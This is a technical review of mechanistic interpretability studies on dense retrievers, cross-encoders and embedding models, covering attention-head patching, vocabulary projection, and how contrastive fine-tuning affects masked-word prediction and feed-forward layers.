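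Patching the residual stream one position at a time showed that, in the early layers, the signal was mainly at the positions of the added word and any earlier occurrences of it. In the last two layers, it moved to the CLS position. The signal had to end up there because the score depends only on the final CLS vector, but the late move is informative because the CLS position could have started collecting the signal in the first layer.

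Heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out individually. (Head 3.8 is head 8 in layer 3, with both counted from zero, so TAS-B's last layer is layer 5.) Patching them recovered more than the entire gain in score. The effect was strong for the top tenth of documents for each query and almost absent for the bottom tenth, so Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff conclude that these heads amplify signs of relevance that are already present. Removing the heads' outputs or replacing them with averages significantly reduced performance.

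In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mostly to other occurrences of itself, so an added "snowfall" would attend to the "snowfall" earlier in the sentence. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 do not do this, and much of the attention in 2.3 goes to the separator token. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff propose that the early heads record the repetition in the residual stream and the middle heads turn it into a broader relevance signal, but they did not test the connection between the two groups. They later corrected an error in their plots. The corrected patching results separate the groups less clearly, although the attention patterns still differ.

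The signal reaches the CLS position in the last two layers, but no single head there had a large effect. A few heads in layer 4 had moderate effects, so several heads may share this step.

### Do the four heads hold up?

Savolainen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original data and found the same four heads. But when they put the query word at the start of the document instead of the end, most heads had effects close to zero, and three of those four heads had the lowest effects. A head that only counted repeated words should respond to both placements.

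Savolainen and colleagues also tried Spanish and Chinese documents. The signal again moved from the query word to the CLS position, but no head stood out, possibly because TAS-B was pretrained in English. In a third test, they doubled the length of each document by adding copies of the word "guantanamo", and compared it with a version that had padding in the same places. Only the CLS position in the later layers had an effect, and almost every head contributed a little. They take this as evidence that the CLS vector holds information about document length. But a document that is half "guantanamo" also has a different subject, so the test does not isolate length.

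Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. After they fixed the error, heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 were still important, but head 3.8 was not. The three remaining heads had a negative effect when the query word came first. They also examined a variant of the test that replaces a query word instead of adding one. The original study had found no important heads with this variant. Only about 10% of the documents contained the word to be replaced, so the two documents in most pairs were identical. Van Marken and Petcu judged the variant too unreliable to use.

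In their own extension, van Marken and Petcu added the same query word up to ten times. Heads 1.0 and 1.9 now had strong negative effects, while 0.9 and 1.6 were mostly positive. For the top-ranked documents, the average size of these effects grew more and more slowly up to about five repetitions, which they link to the rule that each further repetition should add less to the score. However, each effect is divided by the gain from one more repetition. That gain shrinks as repetitions accumulate, so the effect could grow even if the heads' absolute contribution stayed the same. They also excluded document pairs in which one more repetition lowered the score, which made up about 8% of pairs at first and 39% by the tenth repetition.

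*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for patching search models, with a preliminary demonstration on 1,000 texts from a standard retrieval test. In a dense retriever, no head responded strongly to an added query word. The heads that did respond were in the later layers, and they differed between random query words and the most distinctive ones. The effects may have been more diffuse than in the previous sample because these texts were not chosen for large changes in score.

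The evidence for the early heads is therefore fairly narrow. Heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 can raise TAS-B's score for a good English match when a query word appears again at the end. It is unclear whether they matter as much for ordinary documents.

### Heads that write into the final vector

Other heads in TAS-B matter when researchers look for direct contributions to the embedding. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) compared documents that were identical except for gendered words, such as an article on why nursing is a great career choice for women, for men or for "you". The retrievers often scored the versions slightly differently, and the researchers looked for the heads responsible for the difference.

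The experiment used path patching, which measures a head's effect along a chosen route. It copied in one head's output but kept the later attention heads at their original values, so the change could reach the final residual stream only directly or through the feed-forward layers. Ordinary activation patching also counts effects that pass through later heads, so it can highlight an early head that writes nothing useful into the final vector itself.

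In retrievers made from DistilBERT, the main heads were 5.3 and 5.11 in the last layer, with weaker effects from 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages generally reduced the differences in score, but not for the pairs with the largest differences, where the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?".

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff infer that the same heads also carry information about matching words, because they gave more attention to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. But a dense retriever encodes a document without seeing the query, so the heads cannot be matching document words to query words at that stage. They may just attend to words central to the document, which are more likely to appear in queries it answers. That would fit the extra weight that most fine-tuned encoders give to informative words.

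The pooling rule also affected what the heads did. With CLS pooling, the gendered word's position mattered less in later layers and the CLS position mattered more. With mean pooling, the word's position stayed important throughout, and patching the attention outputs had almost no effect. A mean-pooled model needs to move less information between positions because every position already contributes to the embedding.

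The effect sizes here use a different formula from the one above:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1 + (s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

where "low" and "high" are the lower- and higher-scoring versions of the document. The 1 in the denominator prevents tiny score differences from producing huge effects. However, it also means that a patch that restores a difference of 0.1 completely gets an effect of only 0.1. The strongest connection between two heads in TAS-B, from 4.1 to 5.3, had an effect of 0.08, which does not mean that it carried 8% of the difference.

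### A model that reads the query and document together

A cross-encoder processes a query and a document as one text and outputs a relevance score, so its heads can compare the two directly. In Parry and colleagues' demonstration, several heads in a cross-encoder, mostly in the final layers, responded consistently to added query words.

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, traced a circuit through a 12-layer MiniLM cross-encoder. BM25 is an older search formula that counts how often each query word occurs in a document and gives rare words more weight. It also gives diminishing credit for repetitions and adjusts for document length. Lu and colleagues found three groups of heads that together do something similar:

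- Thirteen heads in layers 0 to 8 match query words with identical or similar words in the document.
- Heads 8.10 and 9.11 spread information about the rarest query words across the whole query.
- Heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 pass the result to the CLS position. In head 10.1, the attention that the CLS position pays to a query word correlates at 0.88 with the word's rarity.

Replacing the outputs of the 13 matching heads with averages lowered the mean score of documents with an added query word from 5.1 to −4.4. Lu and colleagues also built a linear formula from those heads' attention weights and a measure of word rarity from the model's embedding table. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with the cross-encoder's, compared with 0.42 for BM25. Some of that advantage comes from the formula having many more adjustable parameters than BM25. On 12 other datasets, the formula ranked documents less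 well than BM25, with a median quality score of 0.43 against 0.50.

This circuit could not work in a dense retriever, where no head attends to both texts at once. TAS-B's repetition heads compare words within one document, and the model compares the document with the query only in the final dot product. A head's importance in a cross-encoder is therefore poor evidence about its role in an embedding model, even if both models come from the same base model.

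### Did the heads exist before fine-tuning?

None of these studies patched a base model. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff and both groups that repeated their work tested only TAS-B, not the DistilBERT encoder it came from, and Lu and colleagues tested only the fine-tuned cross-encoder. The heads they describe could therefore have worked the same way before fine-tuning, changed their function during it, or kept their function and become more influential.

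Some indirect evidence suggests that the base model influences which heads build the embedding. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff tested three retrievers made from DistilBERT, with different training data and pooling rules, and heads 5.3 and 5.11 were the main last-layer heads in all three. Head numbers are arbitrary, so if fine-tuning built these heads from nothing, we would not expect the same two each time. If each model's main heads were a random pair from the 12 in its last layer, all three models would have the same pair about once in 4,400 tries.

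The result for BERT suggests the same thing. In a retriever made from BERT, the main heads in the last layer were 11.3 and 11.11. DistilBERT started as a copy of every other layer of BERT, so its last-layer heads may well come from the BERT heads with the same numbers. The head numbers don't match in the layer below, where the head feeding the last layer was 10.6 in BERT but 4.1, 4.5 or 4.10 in the DistilBERT models. Matching numbers can also be a coincidence. MiniLM's main last-layer head was number 11 too, but its vectors are half as wide as BERT's, so its weights cannot be a direct copy.

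Even if the agreement is real, it has two possible explanations. The heads may already have gathered a text's content in the base model, in which case fine-tuning reused them. Or they may have done something else that was easy to convert, in which case every fine-tuning run overwrote the same heads. Both explanations would give the same head numbers after training.

The repetition heads probably existed before fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues note that other language models also have heads that attend to duplicate tokens, and that these heads contribute to many different tasks. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 are also in the first two layers, which fine-tuning usually changes little. One could check this without patching by running base DistilBERT on the same documents and seeing whether an added "snowfall" already attends to the earlier one.

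### How fine-tuning shifts attention

Comparisons of attention before and after fine-tuning do exist, but they average over heads. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, on inference, sentiment and paraphrase tasks. For each word, they compared a head's attention weights before training, $A$, with those after training, $A'$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

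$$D(A, A') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(A \,\Vert\, R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(A' \,\Vert\, R), \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A')$$

The divergence is 0 if the weights are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 if they do not overlap. If a head splits its attention 50 to 50 between two words before training and 90 to 10 afterwards, the divergence is 0.10.

Attention changed little in the lower and middle layers but drastically in the last ones. Hao and colleagues also put the pretrained weights back into the fine-tuned model one layer at a time. Restoring any of the lowest layers (0 to 10) barely affected the final output, while restoring later layers changed it more. These results support the view that fine-tuning works mainly through the upper layers, at least for these tasks.

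Some of the change in attention may be incidental. Hao and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in their random seed. On the two larger datasets, attention in each pair largely agreed in the lower and middle layers but still differed in the last layers, which suggests that not every change there is necessary for the task.

The layer averages also don't show which heads changed. If one head out of 16 moved all its attention elsewhere and the rest stayed the same, the layer's average would be about 0.04. The average could be the same if all 16 heads shifted slightly. The figures come from classification tasks, so they may not carry over to contrastive training.

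### Is BERT's CLS attention ready for embedding?

Gao and Callan (2021), in *Condenser*, argue that BERT lacks "structural readiness", so fine-tuning uses many of its updates to rearrange attention instead of learning better representations. They draw on an earlier analysis of BERT's attention, which found that in most middle layers the CLS token attends much like any other token and other tokens don't attend to it. The CLS token attends broadly to the whole text only in the last layer.

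They measured this with entropy, which is high when attention is spread widely and low when it is concentrated:

$$H = -\sum_t A_{\mathrm{CLS},t}\,\log A_{\mathrm{CLS},t}$$

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is 0 when the head attends to a single token and 2.08 when it attends equally to eight. The paper that introduced Condenser, a modified version of BERT, averaged this entropy over all heads in a layer and 1,000 sections of Wikipedia. Fine-tuning as a retriever changed the average drastically in BERT, but much less in Condenser and in a model that had already had contrastive pretraining.

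Gao and Callan pretrain Condenser with two temporary layers that predict the masked words, then remove them, which leaves the same structure as BERT-base. The temporary layers receive the CLS vector from the end of the encoder but the other token vectors from halfway up. Any information about the text that the upper six layers compute can therefore reach the temporary layers only through the CLS vector, which forces the CLS position to collect it.

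If BERT's problem is unprepared attention, Condenser should help most when there is little fine-tuning data. It did:

| Test | Training data | BERT | Condenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 500 pairs | 68.6 | 76.6 |
| Sentence similarity | Full set | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Retrieval for Google questions | 1,000 questions | 66.6 | 72.7 |
| Retrieval for Google questions | Full set | 78.4 | 80.1 |

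The similarity scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100, and the retrieval scores are the percentage of questions with an answer among the top 20 passages. On a third task, deciding whether two sentences come from the same section of a Wikipedia article, the models were within a point of each other at every data size. BERT's pretraining included a similar task that used the CLS vector, so its CLS attention may already have suited this one.

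These results support the argument but do not settle it. Condenser starts from BERT's weights and trains for eight more passes through the pretraining data, so a fair comparison would give BERT the same extra training with its ordinary objective. Entropy also doesn't show which tokens a head attends to. A head that switched all its attention from "is" to "guitar" would have the same entropy before and after, so small changes in entropy do not prove that Condenser's heads kept their functions.

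Gao and Callan also argue that a good embedding model should gather information at the CLS position through all its layers. TAS-B, an effective retriever, does not seem to do this for repeated words, since the signal arrives in the last two layers. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in three cross-encoders, where relevance information first accumulates at the query's tokens and reaches the CLS position only in the last few layers. Fine-tuning may thus leave much of this delay in place and mainly change what the CLS token collects in the last layers.

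None of this applies directly to mean-pooled models such as all-mpnet-base-v2, which do not depend on one position to collect the text.

### Testing the same heads before and after

No study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have removed or patched the same attention heads in a masked-language-model encoder before and after fine-tuning it into an embedding model.

The closest comparison comes from models that match images with text. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) switches off each of the 96 heads in a text encoder, one at a time, and measures how the similarity between an image and a negated description changes. It does this for a base model and two versions with further contrastive training, so each head's effect can be compared before and after that training. But the base model had already been trained contrastively, so the comparison cannot show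 how heads change when a model trained to predict masked words is fine-tuned to produce embeddings.

A direct test would run the same patches before and after fine-tuning. This should take little extra work, because MechIR's example code loads plain BERT-base as an embedding model. Choosing what to measure is harder. The base model's CLS vector is a poor embedding, so adding a query word might barely change its score or might even lower it. Dividing a patch's effect by that change could then give large or meaningless values.

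Reporting the raw change in the document vector could avoid the division. Another option is to score both the base model and the fine-tuned model with mean pooling. If a head strongly affected the averaged vector both before and after fine-tuning, but the CLS vector only after, then it would have kept at least part of its function while the way its output reaches the embedding changed. Patching between the two versions of the encoder, instead of between two documents, could then test whether the fine-tuned head still works in the base model.

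## Is the word-prediction machinery reused or overwritten?

BERT's original MLM head can still turn some retrievers' text vectors into sensible words, although fine-tuning never used the head. These retrievers therefore seem to have kept the format BERT uses to represent words at its output. It is less clear whether they can still predict a missing word, because that also depends on the layers that work out which word is missing.

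### Reading a retriever's vector as words

Ram and colleagues tested DPR, a dense retriever with one encoder for questions and another for passages, both fine-tuned from BERT-base. They used a technique called vocabulary projection, passing each text vector through BERT's MLM head with no further training and ranking the whole vocabulary by probability.

There was little reason to expect the pretrained word-prediction head to work on sentence embeddings. Pretraining had fitted it to vectors at single token positions, and fine-tuning had since changed the encoder.

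One example is the question "where do the great lakes meet the ocean". Three of its 20 highest-ranked words come from the question itself: "lakes", "ocean" and "meet". Another six appear in the passage that answers it but not in the question: "river", "canada", "michigan", "border", "north" and "east". Most of the rest are related words such as "shore", "confluence" and "canoe". The passage's own top 20 includes "freshwater", "ontario" and "basin", and shares six words with the question's list. Neither list contains "saint" or "lawrence", although the answer is the Saint Lawrence River.

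To measure this over many questions, Ram and colleagues took the words that each question shares with its answer passage, excluding very common words such as "the", and counted how many appear in the top 20. In the example, the question shares "great", "lakes" and "ocean" with the opening of the passage. The question's top 20 contains "lakes" and "ocean", and the passage's contains "lakes" and "great", so each contains two of the three shared words.

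| Shared words in the top 20 | Base BERT | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Question vector | 16% | 63% |
| Passage vector | 8% | 53% |

In DPR, the 100 highest-ranked words included 78% of shared words for questions and 69% for passages. For 71% of questions, the top-ranked word appeared in both the question and the passage.

A passage contains many words that no one will ask about, so Ram and colleagues also checked which of its words rank highest. They scored each word by one divided by its rank and averaged the scores. In the Great Lakes passage, "lakes" ranks first, "great" fifth and "ocean" below twentieth, which gives an average of about 0.4, or 40 when multiplied by 100 as in this table:

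| Words scored in the passage's ranking | Base BERT, mean pooling | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the passage | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Words in the question | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| Words in both | 1.4 | 26.1 |

They conclude that the passage encoder has learned to predict which of a passage's words will appear in questions about it. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning gives more weight to informative words, as it does in most embedding models, and people tend to ask about those words. Base BERT already had a slight preference for words shared by the question and the passage, scoring them 2.8 times as high as passage words in general, compared with 8.7 times for DPR.

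Fine-tuning may not have created the word format. BERT's pretraining leaves some of the tokens selected for prediction unchanged, so the final vector at "lakes" should already give "lakes" through the head. DPR, which uses the CLS vector, might only have learned to collect this content at the CLS position. However, averaging base BERT's token vectors also collects it, and shared words still ranked very low in the averaged vectors. Averaging may make individual words hard to distinguish, or a component common to all the vectors may outweigh them.

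### Query expansion

DPR's question vectors have a property similar to query expansion, in which a search engine adds related terms to a query so that it can match passages with different wording. Almost 14% of the words in the vectors' top five were absent from the question but present in the answer passage, and such words ranked higher in DPR than in base BERT.

Some of these words are synonyms or related terms, and others are the answer itself. For example, the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?" gave both "justices" and "nine". Since "nine" isn't in the question, the encoder must have learned the association. Ram and colleagues suggest it did so either in pretraining or from similar questions in the fine-tuning data. The second is plausible because DPR's fine-tuning data and these test questions both come from Natural Questions.

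### Token amnesia

DPR often fails on simple questions about particular people and places. For "Where was Michael Jack born?", it failed to find a passage stating that he was born in Folkestone. The word "michael" ranked low in that passage's projection, even though it was in the title. Ram and colleagues call this "token amnesia".

To see whether low word rankings go along with retrieval failures, the researchers took questions for which BM25, the older word-matching formula, found a correct passage in its top five results. They looked up the lowest-ranked word that each question shared with that passage. This word typically ranked much higher when DPR also found the passage than when DPR missed it.

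Their remedy is to add the missing words back. For each vocabulary item $t$, they searched for a vector $s_t$ that makes the MLM head predict $t$ with a probability of about 90% or more. They then changed the vector $e_x$ of a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to

$$e'_x = e_x + \lambda\,\frac{e^{\text{lex}}_x}{\lVert e^{\text{lex}}_x\rVert}, \qquad e^{\text{lex}}_x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{x_i}\, s_{x_i}$$

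where $w_{x_i}$ is larger for rarer words and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the words count. On a set of entity questions, the share with a correct passage in the top 20 rose from 49.7% to 65.4% for DPR, and from 57.6% to 68.5% for an embedding model based on MPNet. BM25 scored 71.4%.

This is limited evidence about the old word format. Adding the same vector for "michael" to a question and a passage makes them more similar whatever that vector is, so an arbitrary vector for each word might also have helped. In a separate comparison on development questions, Ram and colleagues replaced the vectors $s_t$ with BERT's ordinary input vectors for the same words. DPR scored 50.4% without added vectors, 61.8% with the input vectors and 65.2% with vectors found through the head. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the head, although the head's vectors worked better.

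### The first principal component in decoders

*A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (Nie, Zhang and Wu, 2024) studied eight embedding models built from decoders with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. Six were trained contrastively, and the other two were unmodified decoders prompted to give the meaning of the text in one word. A decoder's output layer is simpler than BERT's MLM head because a word's score is just the dot product of its vector with the final vector.

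One test sentence was about a composer who got a job because the game company Ubisoft wanted music with Persian elements. With base GPT-Neo, the top words for the sentence's text vector were mostly punctuation and function words such as "in", "the" and "to". After contrastive training on natural language inference data, the top words included "Persian", "music" and "Iranian".

On 10,000 Wikipedia texts, nearly all the embedding models and the decoders they came from usually had at least one word from the text in their top ten. The clearest difference was in variety. Nie and colleagues measured the share of the collection's distinct words that ranked near the top for at least one text containing them, and it was higher for the embedding models than for the decoders.

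To find out what had changed, they applied a singular value decomposition to the base model's text vectors. This gives a set of directions at right angles, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, ordered by how much of the vectors they account for. If $h_s$ is the base model's vector for text $s$ and $\hat h_s$ is the embedding model's, the average change along direction $j$ is

$$v_j = \mathbb{E}_s\big[(\hat h_s - h_s)^\top u_j\big]$$

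The change along $u_1$, the first principal component, was by far the largest. It was a clear decrease in six of the eight models. One exception was GritLM, which was trained on both the contrastive loss and next-word prediction and showed a small increase.

Nie and colleagues then split each base vector into its first component and everything else:

$$h_s = (u_1^\top h_s)\,u_1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} (u_j^\top h_s)\,u_j$$

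A word's score is the sum of what the two parts contribute. The first component contributed mostly to the scores of uninformative words. Suppose the scores for the sentence about Persian music are as follows, and a shift along $u_1$ halves the first component:

| Word | From the first component | From the rest | Total | Total after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| "Persian" | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

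"Persian" overtakes "the", although nothing specific to this text has changed. Nie and colleagues made the same kind of shift to real base vectors:

$$h_s^{\text{adj}} = h_s + \lambda u_1$$

With $\lambda$ close to $v_1$, informative words rose to the top in examples from four pairs of base and embedding models. The researchers conclude that the base model's text vectors already pointed towards the text's key words, and that the first component hid these words. The adjustment itself requires no training, but they chose $\lambda$ by measuring $v_1$ in an already trained model.

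The analysis also misses changes that differ from text to text, because $v_j$ is an average over texts. If one text's vector changes by (−5, 3) and another's by (−5, −3), the average change is (−5, 0), even though both vectors changed in the second dimension. The analysis measures only how the average text vector moved. Base models' vectors tend to point in similar directions, so $u_1$ probably lies close to that average, and a large negative $v_1$ would mean that training shrank a component that all the text vectors share.

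Nie and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the first component does not match the performance of existing embedding methods. Similarly, in the case of the fall in anisotropy in fine-tuned encoders, removing dominant directions gave only part of the benefit of fine-tuning. Contrastive training must therefore do more than uncover words that were already there.

*LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) describes contrastive training in almost the opposite way, stating that it maps texts into a new space and discards the language model's "output semantics". The two accounts may concern different things. Nie and colleagues looked for words related to the input, whereas *LLM2Vec-Gen* tries to preserve what the model would have written in response. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", a vector could point towards "disease" and "birds" without containing an answer.

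### Training on words instead of pairs

If good embeddings point towards key words, training a model to produce key words might give good embeddings. An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Text2Token* on two decoders, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They kept the output layer fixed and, without using pairs of texts, trained the model so that each text's vector would predict a chosen distribution over words.

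They trained in two stages. For 500 batches, the targets were the text's own nouns, names and adjectives, weighted towards words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. For another 200 batches, the targets came from the base model's predictions, which can include related words that the text does not contain. Each word $w$ got the score

$$\hat y_w = \frac{Q(w \mid s)}{Q(w \mid s) + \bar Q(w)}$$

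where $Q(w \mid s)$ is the probability that the base model gives the word for text $s$, and $\bar Q(w)$ is the average of that probability over many texts. If "the" has a probability of 0.05 for this text and for texts in general, it scores 0.5. If "drum" has 0.01 here and 0.0001 on average, it scores 0.99. Dividing out what is common to all texts serves much the same purpose as shifting the first principal component.

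On 41 benchmark datasets, the best word-target version with Llama 3 averaged 55.3, compared with 53.3 for LLM2Vec, which used unsupervised contrastive training on the same model. With Mistral, the averages were 55.1 and 53.9. With Llama 3, word targets did much better than LLM2Vec on retrieval (41.6 against 22.4) but worse on similarity (72.9 against 75.6) and classification (71.0 against 76.3).

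The choice of target words and the pooling rule both mattered greatly. An earlier method that spreads the target equally over every word in the text averaged only 40.2 with Llama 3. The best versions of *Text2Token* used a prompt to express the text's meaning in one word and took the vector at the last position. With mean pooling and attention in both directions, the Llama 3 version fell to 39.8.

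An and colleagues also found that their training changed the first principal component in a similar way to LLM2Vec's training. The two kinds of training can therefore have similar effects on the output vectors. The comparison covers only the output, so it does not establish that they use the same heads or neurons.

### Do the decoder results apply to encoders?

There is direct evidence that they often do not. In preliminary tests, Nie and colleagues did not see the effect in four smaller embedding models: SimCSE, GTE, Contriever and E5. They left encoders out of their main study for this reason and give no scores for these models. But Ram and colleagues obtained readable words from DPR, the MPNet model and Spider, another retriever made from BERT, although they compared only DPR with its base model.

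Nie and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Small models may change more during fine-tuning, and BERT's head has an extra nonlinear transform between the text vector and the word vectors. The transform cannot fully explain the difference, because DPR's vectors pass through the same head and still give sensible words.

In SimCSE, the extra layer on top of the CLS vector could also explain why BERT's word-prediction head produces unreadable words. Gao and colleagues start this layer from random weights, and the supervised version uses its output as the embedding. BERT's head was never trained on that output, so unreadable words there would be weak evidence about the encoder underneath. The unsupervised version is a fairer test of the encoder because it discards the layer after training.

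Researchers could measure how common the effect is by taking the vectors from all seven encoders before any added layer and passing them through the heads of their own base models. Until then, it is safer to treat readable vectors as a property of some fine-tuned encoders.

### Readable vectors do not require mask filling

Even when a text vector gives sensible words, the encoder may have lost the ability to fill in a mask. To complete "a man is playing [MASK]", it has to infer the missing word from context. Most of the words that Ram and colleagues counted were already in the input, so the encoder only had to carry them to the output.

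Their remedy for token amnesia is an extreme case, a vector $e^{\text{lex}}_x$ that averages word vectors chosen to suit the MLM head. The head could well turn it into a readable list of the text's words. But computing the vector takes only a table lookup and an average, with no attention heads or feed-forward layers, so this computation could never work out which word belongs under a mask. Query expansion is better evidence that learned associations survive, but contrastive training could have taught the model some of those associations.

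Unreadable vectors would not prove that the machinery was overwritten either. If fine-tuning rotated the final vectors, the original head could no longer decode them, but a retrained head could. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says the main limitation of vocabulary projection is that it assumes the vector lies in the same space as the output vocabulary. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) adds that the method misses concepts that do not fit in a single token and directions that do not line up with any word.

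Mean pooling is a reason to expect worse mask filling after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes the final vectors within a sentence much more alike, but the MLM head relies on the vector at the mask being different from its neighbours. If that vector moves close to the sentence average, the head might rank other words in the sentence, such as "playing" or "man", above the masked word "guitar". The vectors could still differ slightly despite having a large component in common, and a retrained head might be able to use that difference.

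### Masked-word prediction after fine-tuning

A direct test is to mask words and see how well the fine-tuned encoder predicts them. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) defines forgetting this way, but notes that a fine-tuned model has no clear need to keep the ability. An embedding model could lose it and still produce excellent embeddings.

*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) applied the original word-prediction head to BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on either sentiment or judging whether sentences are grammatical. Both models got worse at predicting words in Wikipedia text, more so after sentiment training. Restoring the pretrained layers one at a time from the top showed that the damage was in the last layers. Because the head stayed the same, this test cannot show whether the encoders lost the ability to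 predict words or changed their output to a format the head can't use.

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, instead trained a new head on Wikipedia text for each fine-tuned BERT, keeping the BERT itself frozen, and measured the loss on masked words. The table also gives the perplexity, calculated from the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

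| Model | Masked-word loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base BERT | 2.12 | 8.3 |
| Passage re-ranker | 2.06 | 7.8 |
| Question answering, two versions | 2.78 and 2.93 | 16.1 and 18.7 |
| Labelling names in text | 3.76 | 43 |

The re-ranker, a cross-encoder, seems to have lost almost nothing needed for word prediction. Its slight lead over base BERT is probably not a real improvement, because base BERT kept its original head while the re-ranker's new head had extra training on this kind of text.

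An average loss can also obscure losses of specific knowledge. Wallat and colleagues tested factual recall with sentences such as "The capital of Germany is [MASK]" and found that the re-ranker could no longer correctly complete 35% of those BERT could, compared with 53% for a question-answering model.

The differences between tasks may depend partly on which positions the fine-tuning loss uses. A re-ranker usually uses only the final CLS vector, so training does not directly change what the other positions output. Models for question answering and name labelling use the final vectors of all tokens, and they lost more of their word-prediction ability. By the same reasoning, mean pooling might damage word prediction more than CLS pooling does. But the models also had different training data, and neither study tested a sentence-embedding model, so this is only a hypothesis.

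### Adding word prediction back during training

Gao and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting in SimCSE by training on both tasks at once, with the loss

$$\ell + \lambda\,\ell^{\text{mlm}}$$

where $\ell$ is the contrastive loss, $\ell^{\text{mlm}}$ is the masked-word loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They compared several values of $\lambda$ on development data, using BERT-base:

| $\lambda$ | Similarity benchmark | Average of seven classification tasks |
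|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| 0.01 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| 0.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| 1 | 85.1 | 85.8 |

Word prediction slightly lowered the similarity score at every setting, but smaller amounts of it slightly helped classification. In the final results, adding word prediction raised the classification average for every model compared, with larger gains for unsupervised models (0.8 points for BERT-base and 2.1 for RoBERTa-base) than for supervised ones (0.4 and 0.6). Individual tasks could still get worse. For unsupervised BERT, classifying questions by type fell from 89.8 to 87.0, while detecting paraphrases improved from 74.4 to 78.1.

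The classification gains are consistent with ordinary SimCSE losing some word-level information that a classifier could use. They might also come from the extra training itself, which gives the encoder a second task on the same text. Measuring masked-word loss with and without the added term would help distinguish these explanations, but Gao and colleagues report only the embedding scores.

Giving both losses equal weight lowered similarity performance by only 1.1 points. The drop should have been larger if good embeddings required the encoder to give up word prediction. The two tasks can therefore probably share most of an encoder, but they may not do so when training uses the contrastive loss alone.

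*InfoCSE* (2022) argues that the masked-word loss changes a shared encoder too much, so it moves word prediction to an auxiliary network that reconstructs the sentence with help from the encoder's CLS vector. As with Condenser's temporary layers, word prediction then trains the encoder to put more information into the CLS vector, and the encoder no longer has to fill masks at its own output.

Training only MPNet's last two layers was almost enough for grouping papers by topic, which limits how much overwriting is necessary. In a model trained that way, putting back the original last two layers and head would restore the original word predictions exactly.

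If fine-tuning trained all of an encoder's layers, three measurements of word prediction on the same masked sentences could show where any damage lies. If predictions are poor with the original head but good with a retrained one, fine-tuning has mainly changed the output format. If retraining the head does not help but restoring the base model's last layers does, the fine-tuned last layers no longer support word prediction, but the earlier layers still supply the information it needs. If neither helps, the changes extend into the earlier layers.

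## Do the feed-forward layers gain knowledge or only use it differently?

In *Dense Passage Retrieval*, Reichman and Heck (2024) argue that fine-tuning BERT into the retriever DPR adds no knowledge and only gives the encoder more routes to facts that BERT already stored in its feed-forward layers. In *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025) repeated two of the three experiments behind this claim. They found similar results for DPR's question encoder, but partly different ones for its passage encoder and for two other retrievers. All three experiments also have design problems that leave it largely open whether fine-tuning adds knowledge.

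### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a transformer's layers, so they are a natural place to look for stored facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read each layer as a list of pairs. For BERT-base, this means rewriting the feed-forward step as a sum over its 3,072 neurons:

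$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} a_i\,v_i + b_2, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_{1,i})$$

The key $k_i$ is row $i$ of $W_1$, and the value $v_i$ is column $i$ of $W_2$. If the incoming vector $h$ matches the key, the activation $a_i$ is large and the layer adds a large multiple of $v_i$ to the residual stream. These keys and values are weights, so they don't depend on the input, unlike the keys and values that an attention head computes for each token.

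Geva and colleagues tested this view on a 16-layer decoder. They sampled 160 keys and showed graduate students the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or text ending partway through a range of times.

The values were harder to interpret. When Geva and colleagues projected each value onto the vocabulary, its top word matched the next word of the key's strongest example at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's whole output differed from the top word of every individual value. A layer's output is therefore usually a blend of values, and we can't count facts by counting active neurons.

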